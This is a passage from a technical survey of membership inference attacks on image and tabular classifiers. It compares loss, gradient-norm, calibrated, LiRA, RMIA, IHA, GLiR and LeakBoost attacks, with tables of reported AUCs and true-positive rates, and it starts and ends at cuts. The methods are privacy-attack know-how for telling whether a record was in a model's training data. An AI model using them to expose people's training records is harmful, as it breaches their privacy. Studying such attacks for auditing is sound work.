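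In *To Trust or Not To Trust Prediction Scores for Membership Inference Attacks*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting (2021) measured the false positives that result from this overconfidence. They trained a ResNet-18 on 12,500 CIFAR-10 images and called an input a member if its highest class probability was above a cutoff chosen using a reference model. This correctly identified 92% of the members. They then applied the same cutoff to non-members from different sources. The table's last column is calculated from the TPR and the FPRs.

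| Non-members | FPR | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 6.3% | 93% |
| CIFAR-100 images | 14.8% | 89% |
| Photographs of CIFAR-10's classes from STL-10 | 32.7% | 80% |
| CIFAR-10 test images | 44.8% | 74% |
| Photographs of cats' faces | 44.9% | 74% |
| Computer-generated CIFAR-10 images | 51.6% | 70% |
| CIFAR-10 test images with shuffled pixels | 58.4% | 67% |
| CIFAR-10 test images multiplied by 255 | 99.8% | 46% |

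With the same model, members and cutoff, the balanced accuracy ranges from 93% to worse than guessing. Using images of house numbers as non-members would greatly overestimate the test's accuracy, while using images with shuffled pixels would underestimate it. The direction of the error can also depend on the network. On an EfficientNetB0, the false positive rate was 50.0% for CIFAR-10 test images and only 19.2% for images with shuffled pixels.

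These results are compatible with those of Golbari and colleagues. STL-10 has photographs of the same kinds of object as CIFAR-10, and the test flagged fewer of them than of the CIFAR-10 test images. The failures on more unusual inputs also involve tests that use the highest class probability, whichever class that is. A loss or gradient-norm test with correct labels would reject an input that the model confidently misclassifies.

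Filtering out unfamiliar inputs would not solve the problem of the computer-generated images, because they imitate the training data. The test flags about half of them, and a generator can produce any number of them. The evidence from Hintersdorf and colleagues does not support their broader suggestion that no meaningful membership test may exist. They evaluated three tests that apply the same rule to every example, at cutoffs that already flagged about half of the ordinary test images. They did not evaluate any test that compares how the model behaves on an example with how reference models behave on it.

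Hintersdorf and colleagues also found that reducing overconfidence made members easier to identify. They used label smoothing, which trains a model to give the true class a probability slightly below 1, and this made the model less overconfident on unseen images. On the ResNet-18, it raised the test's AUC from 0.775 to 0.871 and lowered the FPR on CIFAR-10 test images from 44.8% to 24.0%. Each figure comes from a single training run. They conclude that overconfidence partly protects the training data, because it gives many non-members the same high scores as members.

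### Reweighting the non-members

An evaluator who cannot get non-members from the same source as the members can sometimes correct for the difference. To test a correction on CIFAR-10, Even and colleagues made 90% of the members clean images and 10% noisy ones, and reversed the proportions for non-members. A loss test had an AUC of about 0.72 on this pool, compared with 0.65 when the non-members had the same mixture as the members.

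To correct the first figure, they trained a separate classifier to estimate the probability $\pi$ that an image came from the members' group, using only the image itself. They then gave each non-member a weight of $\pi/(1-\pi)$. With equal numbers of members and non-members, a clean image has a $\pi$ of 0.9 and a weight of 9, and a noisy one has a $\pi$ of 0.1 and a weight of 1/9. Among 1,000 non-members, the 100 clean images then count as 900 and the 900 noisy ones as 100, which matches the members' mixture. The corrected AUC was about 0.63, close to the 0.65 from matched non-members. The paper's appendix gives slightly different figures for the same experiment, 0.75 before correction and 0.66 after.

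The correction lowers the AUC here, whereas Watson and colleagues' subtraction usually raised it. Both adjustments reduce the influence of difficulty, but in this pool difficulty was helping the test distinguish members from non-members.

Reweighting requires overlap, meaning that every kind of example found among the members must also occur among the non-members. If only a few non-members resemble the members, those few get very large weights and the estimate becomes unstable. In the simulation with differential privacy, Even and colleagues used the true weights, but the uncertainty in the TPR at an FPR of 20% was still almost four times as large after reweighting as with matched non-members. It would probably be worse at an FPR of 0.1%.

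In Golbari and colleagues' mixed pool, a good classifier would put most of the weight on the 5,000 non-members from the target model's own dataset, so an evaluator could use only those. Some text benchmarks take members from before a model's training cutoff and non-members from after it, so they may have no such group. If no non-members resemble the members, reweighting cannot separate the effect of training from the difference between the sources.

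## How can a memorised example be told from an easy one?

Reweighting corrects a comparison between two groups. To find out whether a model has memorised one particular example, a tester has to compare how models behave on that example when they have trained on it and when they have not. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defines memorisation as the difference between two probabilities:

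$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained with } i] - \Pr[\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained without } i] .$$

The rest of the training set stays the same, and the probabilities are over the random choices in training, such as the starting parameters. Feldman treats a label as memorised when the difference exceeds some fixed value, such as 0.5.

The table compares an easy example with a memorised one. Its gradient norms come from the earlier bounds for the last layer of a ten-class model with a feature norm of 10, under the assumption that a typical model's confidence equals the chance of a correct answer.

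| Example | Correct if trained on | Correct if not | Memorisation | Gradient norm if trained on | Gradient norm if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 98% | 0.01 | 0.11–0.14 | 0.21–0.28 |
| Memorised | 97% | 10% | 0.87 | 0.32–0.42 | 9.5–12.7 |

After training, a memorised example and an easy one both have small gradients, but the easy one's is smaller, even if the model was not trained on it. A gradient-norm test would therefore rank an easy non-member as more likely to be in the training set than a memorised member.

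Feldman also shows that the average memorisation over a training set equals, in expectation, the gap between training and test accuracy. A gap of eight percentage points could mean that the model has fully memorised 8% of its examples, or that training on each example made the model slightly more likely to classify it correctly. A tester could identify many members in the first case and almost none in the second. This may help explain why LiRA's success differed so much between models with identical gaps.

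### Which examples do models memorise?

Feldman argues that accurate models have to memorise some examples because real data have a long tail of rare kinds, such as an unusual species of bird photographed from an odd angle. A training set may contain only one example of a rare kind, so the model cannot infer its label from the other examples. Memorising the label helps if similar examples turn up later, but not if the example is an outlier or mislabelled. A single example is not enough to distinguish these cases, so the best strategy is to memorise them all. In one of Feldman's calculations, with 50,000 training examples drawn from 50,000 kinds, about 17% of the examples are the only ones of their kind, and a model that fails to fit them has an error rate about seven percentage points above the best possible.

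Measuring memorisation directly would mean retraining the model many times without each example, which takes millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000 examples. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead trained thousands of models on random subsets containing 70% of the data. Each example was in some models' training subsets and not in others', so the same models gave estimates for the whole dataset. On ImageNet, about 32% of examples had an estimated memorisation of at least 0.3, and these were a mixture of atypical images, outliers and mislabelled images. Removing them lowered test accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for a random set of the same size, so some of the memorisation was useful.

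As a shortcut, Feldman and Zhang also trained a network once on all the data, kept its features, and retrained only the last layer on each subset. The resulting estimates failed completely to detect memorised examples, which suggests that most of the memorisation is in the earlier layers. A test on last-layer gradients could still work, because those gradients depend on features that the earlier layers produce. But a reference model should not share features with the target model, since those features may already contain the influence of the example that the tester is trying to remove.

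"Memorisation" has other meanings too. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) distinguishes Feldman's label memorisation from exact memorisation in language models.

### Subtracting the difficulty

A tester with only the target model cannot observe how that model would have behaved without the example, but reference models that did not train on the example provide an estimate. Suppose an easy non-member has a gradient norm of 0.1 on both the target and the reference models, while a hard member has 1.0 on the target and 2.0 on the references. If the score is the negative gradient norm, the non-member gets −0.1 and the member gets −1.0, so the test wrongly ranks the non-member first. Subtracting the reference scores gives 0 for the non-member and 1.0 for the member, which correctly ranks the member first.

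Watson and colleagues call this difficulty calibration. For a membership score $s$, a target model $h$ and reference models $g$, the calibrated score is

$$s^{\text{cal}}(h,x) = s(h,x) - \mathbb{E}_g[s(g,x)] .$$

They divided each dataset into a private and a public part. They trained the target model on half of the private part and used the other half as non-members. In most experiments, they trained a single reference model on the public part, so its training data included none of the candidates. The table gives AUCs for the loss and the gradient norm. "Augmented" means the target model was also trained on altered copies of its images.

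| Dataset | Loss | Loss, calibrated | Gradient norm | Gradient norm, calibrated | Gradient norm, ten reference models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.676 | 0.731 | 0.678 | 0.787 | 0.796 |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | 0.603 | 0.690 | 0.603 | 0.666 | 0.746 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.911 | 0.903 | 0.912 | 0.924 | 0.933 |
| CIFAR-100, augmented | 0.812 | 0.844 | 0.811 | 0.856 | 0.891 |
| MNIST | 0.505 | 0.519 | 0.504 | 0.514 | 0.525 |
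| ImageNet | 0.547 | 0.557 | 0.540 | 0.511 | – |

Before calibration, the loss and the gradient norm have almost identical AUCs on every dataset, as expected if both mostly measure confidence. On CIFAR-10, calibration raises the gradient norm's AUC by 0.109 and the loss's by 0.055. The improvement on CIFAR-100 is small, partly because the model was so overfitted that the gap attack alone had an AUC of 0.854.

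The attack's accuracy did not improve in the same way. For the gradient norm, it rose from 71.9% to 72.0% on CIFAR-10 and fell from 91.5% to 87.6% on CIFAR-100. The main benefit is at low false-positive rates, where Watson and colleagues show results for the loss but not for the gradient norm. At these rates on CIFAR-10, the raw loss performed close to guessing, and the calibrated loss performed far better.

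A calibrated version of the gap attack shows both why subtraction works and why it is unreliable. It flags an example as a member only if the target model classifies it correctly and the reference model does not. Watson and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model was 95% accurate on its training data and 74% accurate on other data, so the ordinary gap attack flags 95% of members and 74% of non-members. The calibrated version flags roughly 21% to 23% of members, along with the non-members on which the two models disagree by chance, about 8% to 12% in their CIFAR experiments. In a pool with equal numbers of members and non-members, precision would rise from 56% to between 63% and 74%.

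There is also a theoretical argument for calibrating the loss. Assume that training produces a model with a probability proportional to $e^{-L}$, where $L$ is its total loss on the training set. For a model $h$, the likelihood ratio between training with and without $x$ is then

$$\frac{e^{-\ell(h,x)}}{\mathbb{E}_g\big[e^{-\ell(g,x)}\big]} ,$$

where the models $g$ have trained on everything except $x$. Since $e^{-\ell}$ is the confidence, this is the target model's confidence divided by the average confidence of the reference models. Taking logarithms gives something close to the calibrated loss. Watson and colleagues suggest that the analysis extends to any score, including the gradient norm, but the assumption is about the loss, so the case for calibrating the norm is mainly empirical.

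### The likelihood-ratio attack

Subtraction uses only the average reference score. It treats a difference of 1.0 in the same way whether the example's score normally varies by 0.1 between models or by 3. LiRA, the attack that Carlini and colleagues developed, also takes this variation into account. Its full, online version works as follows:

1. Train many reference models on random halves of the available data, so that half of the models have trained on any given candidate.
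2. Record each reference model's confidence $p$ on the candidate and convert it to $\phi(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.
3. Fit one normal distribution to the values from models that trained on the candidate, and another to the values from models that did not.
4. Compute $\phi$ for the target model and divide its density under the first distribution by its density under the second.

This ratio is the membership score. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test can find more members at a given FPR than a cutoff on the true likelihood ratio. LiRA only approximates that ratio, because it reduces the whole model to one number and assumes normal distributions.

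For the two examples in the first table, suppose that $\phi$ is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and is centred on the confidences given there. If the target model's confidence on the memorised example is 0.97, $\phi$ is 3.5, which is the average for models that trained on it and 5.7 standard deviations above the average for models that did not. The likelihood ratio is about ten million, although a normal distribution is unreliable so far into its tail. If the confidence on the easy example is 0.99, the ratio is only 1.3, so the higher confidence is almost no evidence that the example was in the model's training set.

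Carlini and colleagues trained 1,024 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and plotted the losses for four photographs. The photographs differ in whether their loss is low or high when a model has not trained on them, and in whether it is low or high when a model has. A cutoff on the loss cannot distinguish a photograph whose loss is low in both cases from one whose loss is low only after training.

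They also added the parts of LiRA one by one to measure how much each contributes. The table shows the resulting TPR on CIFAR-10 at an FPR of 0.1%. In the offline version, the tester can train the reference models before knowing which examples to test.

| Method | Offline | Online |
|---|---|---|
| One cutoff on the loss | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| A separate cutoff for each example | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| Loss replaced by $\phi$ | 4.7% | 1.9% |
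| Normal distributions | 4.7% | 5.6% |
| Several altered copies of each image | 7.1% | 8.4% |

Watson and colleagues' calibration provides the first offline improvement, raising the TPR from 0.0% to 1.3%. Replacing the loss with $\phi$ then more than triples the TPR. The conversion makes the values roughly normal and preserves differences between very confident predictions. An increase in confidence from 0.999 to 0.9999 lowers the loss by only 0.0009 but raises $\phi$ by 2.3. The gradient norm has the same weakness as the loss, because the two are nearly proportional at high confidence. Comparing the logarithms of gradient norms would probably work better than subtracting the norms.

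To see which examples are easiest to detect, Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 unusual images to CIFAR-10's training set and measured how far apart the two distributions were for each one. CIFAR-10 photographs with random labels were much easier to detect than ordinary training images. Correctly labelled images from another dataset were only slightly easier, and CIFAR-100 images with random labels fell in between. This fits Feldman's account, since a model can't predict a random label without memorising it.

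### Likelihood ratios for gradient norms

There is little evidence on how well calibrated gradient norms work at low FPRs. Carlini and colleagues note that access to gradients raised the AUC of attacks in earlier work, but they leave open whether it also helps at low FPRs. Watson and colleagues report an AUC of 0.787 for the calibrated norm, but this does not establish how well it works at low FPRs.

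Input gradients have given more promising results. Huang and colleagues fitted normal distributions to the norms of explanations, as LiRA does for $\phi$. For explanations that multiply the input gradient by the input, an attack using the 1-norm again had a TPR of 9.3% on CIFAR-10 at an FPR of 0.1%, compared with 7.8% for the Euclidean norm and 5.4% for a loss-based version of LiRA. With saliency maps, the 1-norm attack identified 21% of members on a dataset of food photographs, but only 1.2% on one of German traffic signs.

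An input-gradient norm can identify members at low FPRs when the test compares it with reference models, but parameter gradients may behave differently. The comparison with the loss may also be unfair. Huang and colleagues describe their baseline as using the cross-entropy loss, and Carlini and colleagues found that LiRA performs poorly on the loss unless the tester first transforms it to make its distribution closer to normal.

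A test can also use more of the gradient than its norm. *Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy* (2023) reports that a likelihood-ratio test on gradients detected members of models trained for only five steps, on which the loss-based test did not work.

### Comparing the candidate with other examples

RMIA, the "robust membership inference attack" from *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, needs fewer reference models. It divides the target model's confidence on the candidate by the reference models' average confidence on it, and compares this ratio with the same ratio for many random examples from the population. The membership score is the share of those examples whose ratio is lower than the candidate's, optionally by some minimum factor.

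If half of the reference models have trained on each candidate, the memorised example from the first table has an average reference confidence of 0.535, so its ratio as a member is 0.97/0.535 = 1.81. The easy example's ratio is 1.005 as a member and 0.995 as a non-member. The memorised example will therefore have a higher ratio than almost every random example, while the easy one will get a middling score whether or not it is a member. When the minimum factor is 1, the score is a percentile, so a cutoff of 0.999 should give an FPR of about 0.1%. This makes it easier for an outsider to choose the cutoff.

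*Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning* (2024) credits the comparison with random examples for RMIA's success with few reference models. Zarifzadeh and colleagues report these results on CIFAR-10:

| Reference models | RMIA: AUC | RMIA: TPR at 0.01% FPR | LiRA: AUC | LiRA: TPR at 0.01% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, offline | 0.69 | 1.19% | 0.53 | 0.48% |
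| 4, offline | 0.71 | 2.91% | 0.55 | 0.97% |
| 127, offline | 0.72 | 4.18% | 0.55 | 1.37% |
| 254, online | 0.72 | 4.31% | 0.72 | 3.39% |

RMIA has a clear advantage when there are few reference models. With 254 models, the AUCs are equal and the difference in TPR is about as large as the variation between target models. RMIA's AUC hardly depends on the number of reference models, but its TPR more than triples when that number rises from one to 127, so a tester who looks only at AUC would conclude that extra models don't help. Zarifzadeh and colleagues note that offline LiRA did much worse in their experiments than in the original LiRA paper, even with the original code.

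### Cost and mismatched reference models

LiRA's reference models take a lot of computation. Carlini and colleagues found little benefit beyond 64 models, but the attack deteriorated quickly with fewer, in which case they recommend estimating a single variance for all examples. In *Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?* (2024), He, Yang and colleagues timed attacks on a CIFAR-10 model using one graphics card. Watson and colleagues' calibration took about half an hour and offline LiRA almost 14 hours. He, Yang and colleagues estimated that online LiRA would take more than 200,000 hours if the tester trained new models for every candidate. Carlini and colleagues avoid this by training models on random halves of the data and reusing them for all candidates, but that requires knowing the candidates in advance.

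Watson and colleagues offer testers with white-box access a way to get a reference model with less computation than training one from scratch. The tester copies the target model and trains the copy further on other data. The copy gradually loses what was distinctive about its original training examples and can then serve as the reference model. On CIFAR-10, the gradient norm reached an AUC of 0.762 with this kind of reference model, compared with 0.787 with one trained from scratch.

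Reference models must also resemble the target model. Carlini and colleagues found that LiRA worked just as well when the reference models were trained on different examples from the same source. When the target was trained on CIFAR-10 and the reference models on similar ImageNet photographs, the TPR fell but the AUC rose, which they could not explain. Changing the training algorithm made little difference, and using a different architecture lowered the TPR against one public model from 5% to 4%. LiRA's performance fell most when they guessed wrongly how the developer had altered the training images.

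Mismatch can also create false positives. If the reference models were trained on data from a different source, the target model may outperform them on every example that resembles its own training data, including non-members. Subtraction then gives all these examples high scores, so the test detects the source instead of membership.

### Hard non-members

Calibration can also raise the scores of non-members that a cutoff on the uncalibrated score would have rejected easily. He and colleagues grouped the candidates for a CIFAR-10 model by their loss on that model. Among examples with losses below 0.002, calibration clearly separated some members from non-members. Among examples with losses of 1 or more, it raised the scores of about half the non-members, some to above 7.

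A hard non-member might have a loss of 2 on the target model and 9 on the reference model, giving it a calibrated score of 7, while the memorised example in the first table scores only about 2.3. Yet the non-member's loss of 2 means a confidence of 14%, which is good evidence that the target model did not train on it. He and colleagues explain such scores by chance differences between models. A calibrated score contains the random variation of both the target and the reference model, so it varies more than either score alone. Averaging over many reference models reduces their share of the noise, but not the target model's. Noise might also explain why calibration hurt the gradient norm on ImageNet, where the original signal was weak and there was only one reference model.

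The gradient norm should suffer less from extreme losses. The error vector's length cannot exceed √2, so in a ten-class model, its lengths at losses of 2 and 9 differ by at most 0.5. Training on the memorised example changes the length by at least 0.9. If feature norms are equal, calibrated last-layer gradients therefore rank these two examples correctly, while the calibrated loss ranks them the wrong way round. This may be one reason calibration helped the gradient norm more than the loss on CIFAR-10.

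Shi, Ouyang and Wang (2024), in *Learning-Based Difficulty Calibration for Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks*, suggest another cause. Some non-members have a low loss on the target model and a high loss on the reference model, probably because the target trained on very similar examples. More reference models would not correct this, since the difference comes from the target's training data, even though that data does not include the candidate.

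Both papers propose using the raw score alongside the calibrated one. He and colleagues train a stand-in for the target model, so that they know the stand-in's members, and then train a small neural network to predict membership from both scores. A high calibrated score then has little effect on the prediction if the loss is also high. With four reference models, their method, RAPID, found 5.1% of members at an FPR of 0.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.4% for calibration alone and 2.2% for offline LiRA. For gradient norms on CINIC-10, adding the raw score raised the AUC from 0.662 to 0.746, and He and colleagues report that the TPR at low FPRs also improved. Shi and colleagues also include the example's label and information about its neighbours, and need only one stand-in and one reference model. Their method found 53% of members at a precision of 80%.

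The raw score also improved offline LiRA, raising its AUC from 0.534 to 0.775 and doubling its TPR to 4.5%. Offline LiRA tests only whether the target model is unusually confident compared with models that were not trained on the example. It therefore gives an ordinary score to a non-member that every model gets wrong, whereas the raw score would rank that example near the bottom. This probably explains why offline LiRA often has a lower AUC than a single cutoff on the loss. Online LiRA also uses models trained on the example, so it can detect that the target's loss is too high for a member.

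Adding the raw score back improves the membership test but makes it a less pure measure of memorisation. If members and non-members come from a random split, a high loss is valid evidence against membership because training would usually have lowered it. If the non-members come from other datasets, a high loss may mean only that they are unfamiliar to the model, and a network that has learned to use the raw score will also use that difference to separate the two groups.

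## Do gradients reveal anything the loss does not?

LiRA uses only a model's outputs, yet at low false-positive rates it finds far more members than the gradient norm does. But Nasr and colleagues' attack did better with gradients than with outputs on all five of their models, and the calibrated gradient norm had a higher AUC than the calibrated loss on CIFAR-10. Theorists disagree about whether a model's parameters hold any evidence of membership that its losses do not.

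### The argument that the loss is enough

The same training data can produce many different models, because training involves chance. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, assume that the probability density of ending up with parameters $\theta$ is

$$p(\theta \mid \text{training set}) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(-\tfrac{1}{T}\sum_i \ell(\theta, z_i)\Big) ,$$

where the sum runs over the training examples $z_i$ and the temperature $T$ sets how much chance matters. Physicists call this a Boltzmann distribution. Watson and colleagues' argument for calibrating the loss makes the same assumption with $T = 1$.

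For any temperature, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio in that argument is, for a candidate $z$,

$$\frac{\tau(z) - \ell(\theta,z)}{T} ,$$

where the threshold $\tau(z)$ is the typical loss of $z$ on models that have trained on the other examples but not on $z$. The target model's parameters affect the ratio only through its loss on $z$, so a tester who can estimate $\tau(z)$ gains nothing from white-box access.

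The theorem supports a separate cutoff for each example, not one cutoff for all of them. A gradient-based test can therefore beat the raw loss without contradicting it, and this happened in one of Sablayrolles and colleagues' own experiments. They trained a logistic regression to tell trucks from boats and scored each image by

$$-(\theta - \theta_0)\cdot\nabla\ell(\theta_0, z) ,$$

where $\theta_0$ are the parameters of a model trained on separate data. The score is high if the target model differs from the other model in the direction that training on $z$ would have moved it. With 400 images, half of them members, this test was right 57.0% of the time, compared with 54.4% for a single cutoff on the loss and 52.1% for the gap attack. With 6,000 images, the figures were 51.8%, 51.0% and 50.7%.

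However, when the two models are close, the gradient score is approximately $\ell(\theta_0,z) - \ell(\theta,z)$, which is the calibrated loss. The improvement may come entirely from having a reference model. The test also doesn't work on neural networks, because two networks can compute the same function with very different parameters. Sablayrolles and colleagues ran only loss-based tests on their networks, so those experiments don't show whether white-box access would have helped.

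### What changes under stochastic gradient descent

*Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* (Suri, Zhang and Evans, 2024) keeps the likelihood ratio but rejects the Boltzmann assumption. That assumption fits an algorithm that adds carefully chosen random noise at each step and gradually shrinks its steps to zero. Ordinary SGD takes larger steps, and its noise comes from the random choice of examples in each batch.

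The source of the noise affects where training is likely to stop. Suppose the loss near a minimum curves 100 times as sharply along one parameter as along another. Under the Boltzmann assumption, the final parameters spread ten times as far along the flatter direction, because moving that way raises the loss less. But SGD's noise is stronger in the sharper direction. In the theory that Suri and colleagues use, the two effects nearly cancel when the steps are small, so the spread is about equal in both directions. The probability of a set of parameters then depends mainly on its distance from the minimum, which the loss does not determine.

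A tester can estimate the distance with the Hessian $H$, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Multiplying a gradient by $H^{-1}$ converts it into an estimated displacement of the parameters. Let $g$ be the candidate's gradient, and let $G$ be the sum of the other training examples' gradients divided by the size of the training set, $n$. Leaving out the small terms for weight decay, which penalises large parameters, the score is

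$$\frac{\ell(\theta,z)}{1+\mu} \;-\; \frac{1}{\eta}\Big[\tfrac{1}{n}\lVert H^{-1}g\rVert^2 + 2\,(H^{-1}G)\cdot(H^{-1}g)\Big] ,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\mu$ the momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. The first term in the brackets depends on the length of the candidate's estimated displacement, and the second on how well it aligns with the displacement for the rest of the training data. A higher loss seems to raise the score here, but Suri and colleagues argue that the bracketed terms normally outweigh it.

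The derivation itself assumes that the loss is quadratic near the minimum, that training has settled into a steady state around it, and that the minimum loss is not zero. It also assumes that each example's loss is close to the average, and that removing the candidate changes neither the Hessian nor the minimum loss. These assumptions are least likely to hold for overfitted networks, whose training loss is nearly zero, and for outliers, which are often the easiest members to detect. So Suri and colleagues give good reason to doubt that the black-box result applies to SGD, but their formula only approximates the best test.

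They tested it as the Inverse Hessian Attack (IHA). The TPRs in the table are at an FPR of 0.1%.

| Data and model | Loss: AUC | Loss: TPR | LiRA: AUC | LiRA: TPR | IHA: AUC | IHA: TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase100, two-layer network | 0.531 | 0.00% | 0.644 | 0.98% | 0.703 | 7.52% |
| Smaller Purchase100, two-layer network | 0.589 | 0.00% | 0.743 | 2.79% | 0.791 | 18.99% |
| MNIST digits, odd or even, linear model | 0.500 | 0.09% | 0.568 | 0.63% | 0.542 | 0.51% |
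| Fashion-MNIST, two-layer network | 0.507 | 0.10% | 0.578 | 0.63% | 0.594 | 0.89% |

IHA uses no reference models, yet it clearly beats LiRA on the shopping data and is close to it on the images. IHA does slightly worse than LiRA on the linear model, even though that model should fit the theory best.

The networks are tiny, with 32 hidden units for Purchase100 and six for Fashion-MNIST, because the Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter. For a ResNet-18, with about 11 million parameters, it would have some 120 trillion entries. An approximation that avoids storing the matrix gave almost the same results but took 85 seconds per record. IHA is also sensitive to damping, a constant that Suri and colleagues add to the Hessian's eigenvalues to make the inverse stable. On a four-layer network, its TPR was 0.16%, compared with 9.09% for LiRA, but rose to 12.12% when they increased the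 damping. They don't yet know how to choose the damping before an audit.

### What the length leaves out

Suri and colleagues also tested parts of the IHA score separately on the smaller Purchase100 dataset. The length term alone had an AUC of 0.591 and a TPR of 0.09% at an FPR of 0.1%, no better than the loss. The alignment term alone had an AUC of 0.704 and a TPR of 0.70% at the same FPR. Together, the two terms reached 0.779 and 16.65%, and adding the loss raised these to 0.791 and 19.00%. Most of the signal therefore depends on the gradient's direction relative to the gradients of the other examples.

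The line fitted earlier to five points, $y = 0.8 + 0.4x$, shows why a gradient's direction matters. Suppose a tester knows the first four training points and has to decide whether the fifth was (9, 4) or (9, 4.8). The line passes through (9, 4.4), so both candidates have a loss of 0.08 and a gradient norm of 3.62. But their gradients point in opposite directions, (0.40, 3.60) for (9, 4) and (−0.40, −3.60) for (9, 4.8). The gradients of the four known points add up to (−0.40, −3.60). All five must add up to zero at the minimum, so the fifth gradient is (0.40, 3.60) and the missing point was (9, 4).

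Calibrating the loss would not settle this case. A reference model trained on the four known points predicts 9 at $x = 9$, which gives the two candidates losses of 12.5 and 8.8. Both losses are far above 0.08, so a calibrated test would classify both candidates as members.

The same balance explains the two terms in IHA. If the model reached its minimum without the candidate, the other examples' gradients cancel, so $G$ is zero and the bracket equals $+\lVert H^{-1}g\rVert^2/n$. If the candidate was in the training set, $G$ must equal $-g/n$, and the bracket equals $-\lVert H^{-1}g\rVert^2/n$. The gradient's length affects only the strength of the evidence, because the sign depends on its direction.

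This calculation requires the tester to know every other training record. When Suri and colleagues estimated $G$ from 90% of those records, the TPR fell from 19.09% to 4.17%. With 80%, it was 1.59%, below LiRA's 2.79%. With 20%, the AUC was 0.577, slightly below the loss's AUC. IHA may suit a developer auditing its own model, but an outsider will rarely know enough of the training data to use it.

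To check whether knowing the other records explains IHA's success, Suri and colleagues gave the same knowledge to a black-box test, which trained 100 reference models on those records for each candidate. Its AUC was 0.737, compared with 0.791 for IHA. They attribute the difference to IHA's access to the model's parameters. But a tester who can compute gradients can also make better use of the known records, so the comparison does not separate the two advantages.

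IHA and LiRA also identify different examples as members. On a sample of 500 members, at an FPR of 30%, LiRA identified 65% and IHA 64%, but the two tests gave the same result for only 44% of the sample. Two unrelated tests with those rates would give the same result for about 54%. At an FPR of 5%, the results matched for 72% of the sample, slightly more than the 65% expected from unrelated tests. IHA therefore isn't just a more precise measurement of what LiRA measures, at least when the tester knows the rest of the training set.

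### Other ways to use the gradient

Leino and Fredrikson's *Stolen Memories* (2020) presents a more direct attack. According to Golbari and colleagues, it gets a strong signal from gradient norms alone and improves with a classifier trained to distinguish members' gradients from non-members'. Golbari and colleagues could not include the attack in their comparison because its code is unavailable.

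Cohen and Giryes (2024) use an example's self-influence, an estimate of how much training on the example changes the model's loss on it:

$$g^\top H^{-1} g .$$

In least squares, self-influence is the squared residual multiplied by the leverage, so the candidates (9, 4) and (9, 4.8) get the same score. It includes the curvature of the loss, but it is still a kind of squared length and does not compare the candidate's gradient with those of other training examples. It also contains the error vector twice, so if the model's error on an example falls to a tenth and nothing else changes, the score falls to a hundredth. Confidence can therefore easily dominate the score.

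With an exact Hessian on Purchase100, Suri and colleagues found that self-influence had the same AUC as the loss, 0.531, and a TPR of 0.10% at an FPR of 0.1%, the same as guessing. Golbari and colleagues had to adapt the method because the original gives only yes-or-no answers and needs known members to set its thresholds. They treated scores closer to zero as stronger evidence of membership. On CIFAR-10, at an FPR of 0.01%, this version had a TPR of 0.01% in the matched pool and 0.05% in the mixed one. Their approximation of the inverse Hessian was rough, but Suri and colleagues' result with an exact Hessian suggests that this was not the main problem.

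The Gradient Likelihood Ratio attack (GLiR), from *Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy*, does use direction, but in a different setting. Its tester watches the training and sees the average gradient $m$ of each batch, as a participant in federated learning might. The tester also computes gradients for other data from the same source to estimate their mean $\bar g$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. For a batch of $n$ examples, the test statistic is

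$$S = (n-1)\,(m-g)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (m-g) .$$

Including an example in the batch pulls the average towards that example's gradient, so a small $S$ is evidence of membership. But an unusual gradient is far from the average whether or not its example was in the batch, so GLiR compares $S$ with the distribution expected for a non-member. This is a non-central chi-squared distribution that depends on the candidate's distance from the mean, $K = (g-\bar g)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(g-\bar g)$. The comparison therefore accounts for each example's difficulty, as difficulty calibration does, but without reference models.

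In the CIFAR-10 experiment, GLiR attacked a layer with 650 parameters and a batch of 500 images. A typical gradient is √650, or about 25, standard deviations from the mean. Including it moves the batch average by 1/500 of that distance, which is 1.14 times the average's random variation. In theory, this gives an AUC of about 0.79 and a TPR of 2.6% at an FPR of 0.1%. Real attacks were weaker because the tester had to estimate the mean and covariance. With a batch of 50,000 and the same layer, the shift would be only 0.11 standard deviations and the AUC about 0.53. Watching five steps instead of one helped little because the model's gradients barely changed between steps.

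*LeakBoost* applies GLiR to finished models. It starts with an image of random noise and adjusts the pixels until the image activates the model's internal layers much as the candidate does. It then runs GLiR on the new image. The table shows TPRs on CIFAR-10 at an FPR of 0.1%.

| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | GLiR: AUC | GLiR: TPR | With LeakBoost: AUC | With LeakBoost: TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
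| Small vision transformer | 72% | 68% | 0.534 | 0.06% | 0.811 | 2.39% |
| AlexNet | 94% | 80% | 0.578 | 0.11% | 0.885 | 3.05% |
| DenseNet | 99% | 90% | 0.557 | 0.15% | 0.546 | 0.37% |
| ResNet-18 | 99.8% | 89% | 0.584 | 0.13% | 0.530 | 0.08% |

The large gains are on the two models that fit their training data least well, which is surprising if the test detects memorisation. The paper suggests that the adjusted images help GLiR because it relies on gradients, but they did not consistently improve self-influence, which also relies on gradients. The paper also describes GLiR inconsistently. Its formula compares the candidate's gradient with the average gradients of members and non-members, but its implementation uses the original attack's chi-squared approach. It would be useful to run LeakBoost on a model trained on neither group, since the members came from CIFAR-10's official training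 set and the non-members from its test set. The paper does not compare LeakBoost with LiRA.

### Reconstructing the parameters

Golbari and colleagues' attack, ImpMIA, compares gradients with the parameters themselves. By the formula for the loss gradient, one step of SGD on an example with true class $y$ adds

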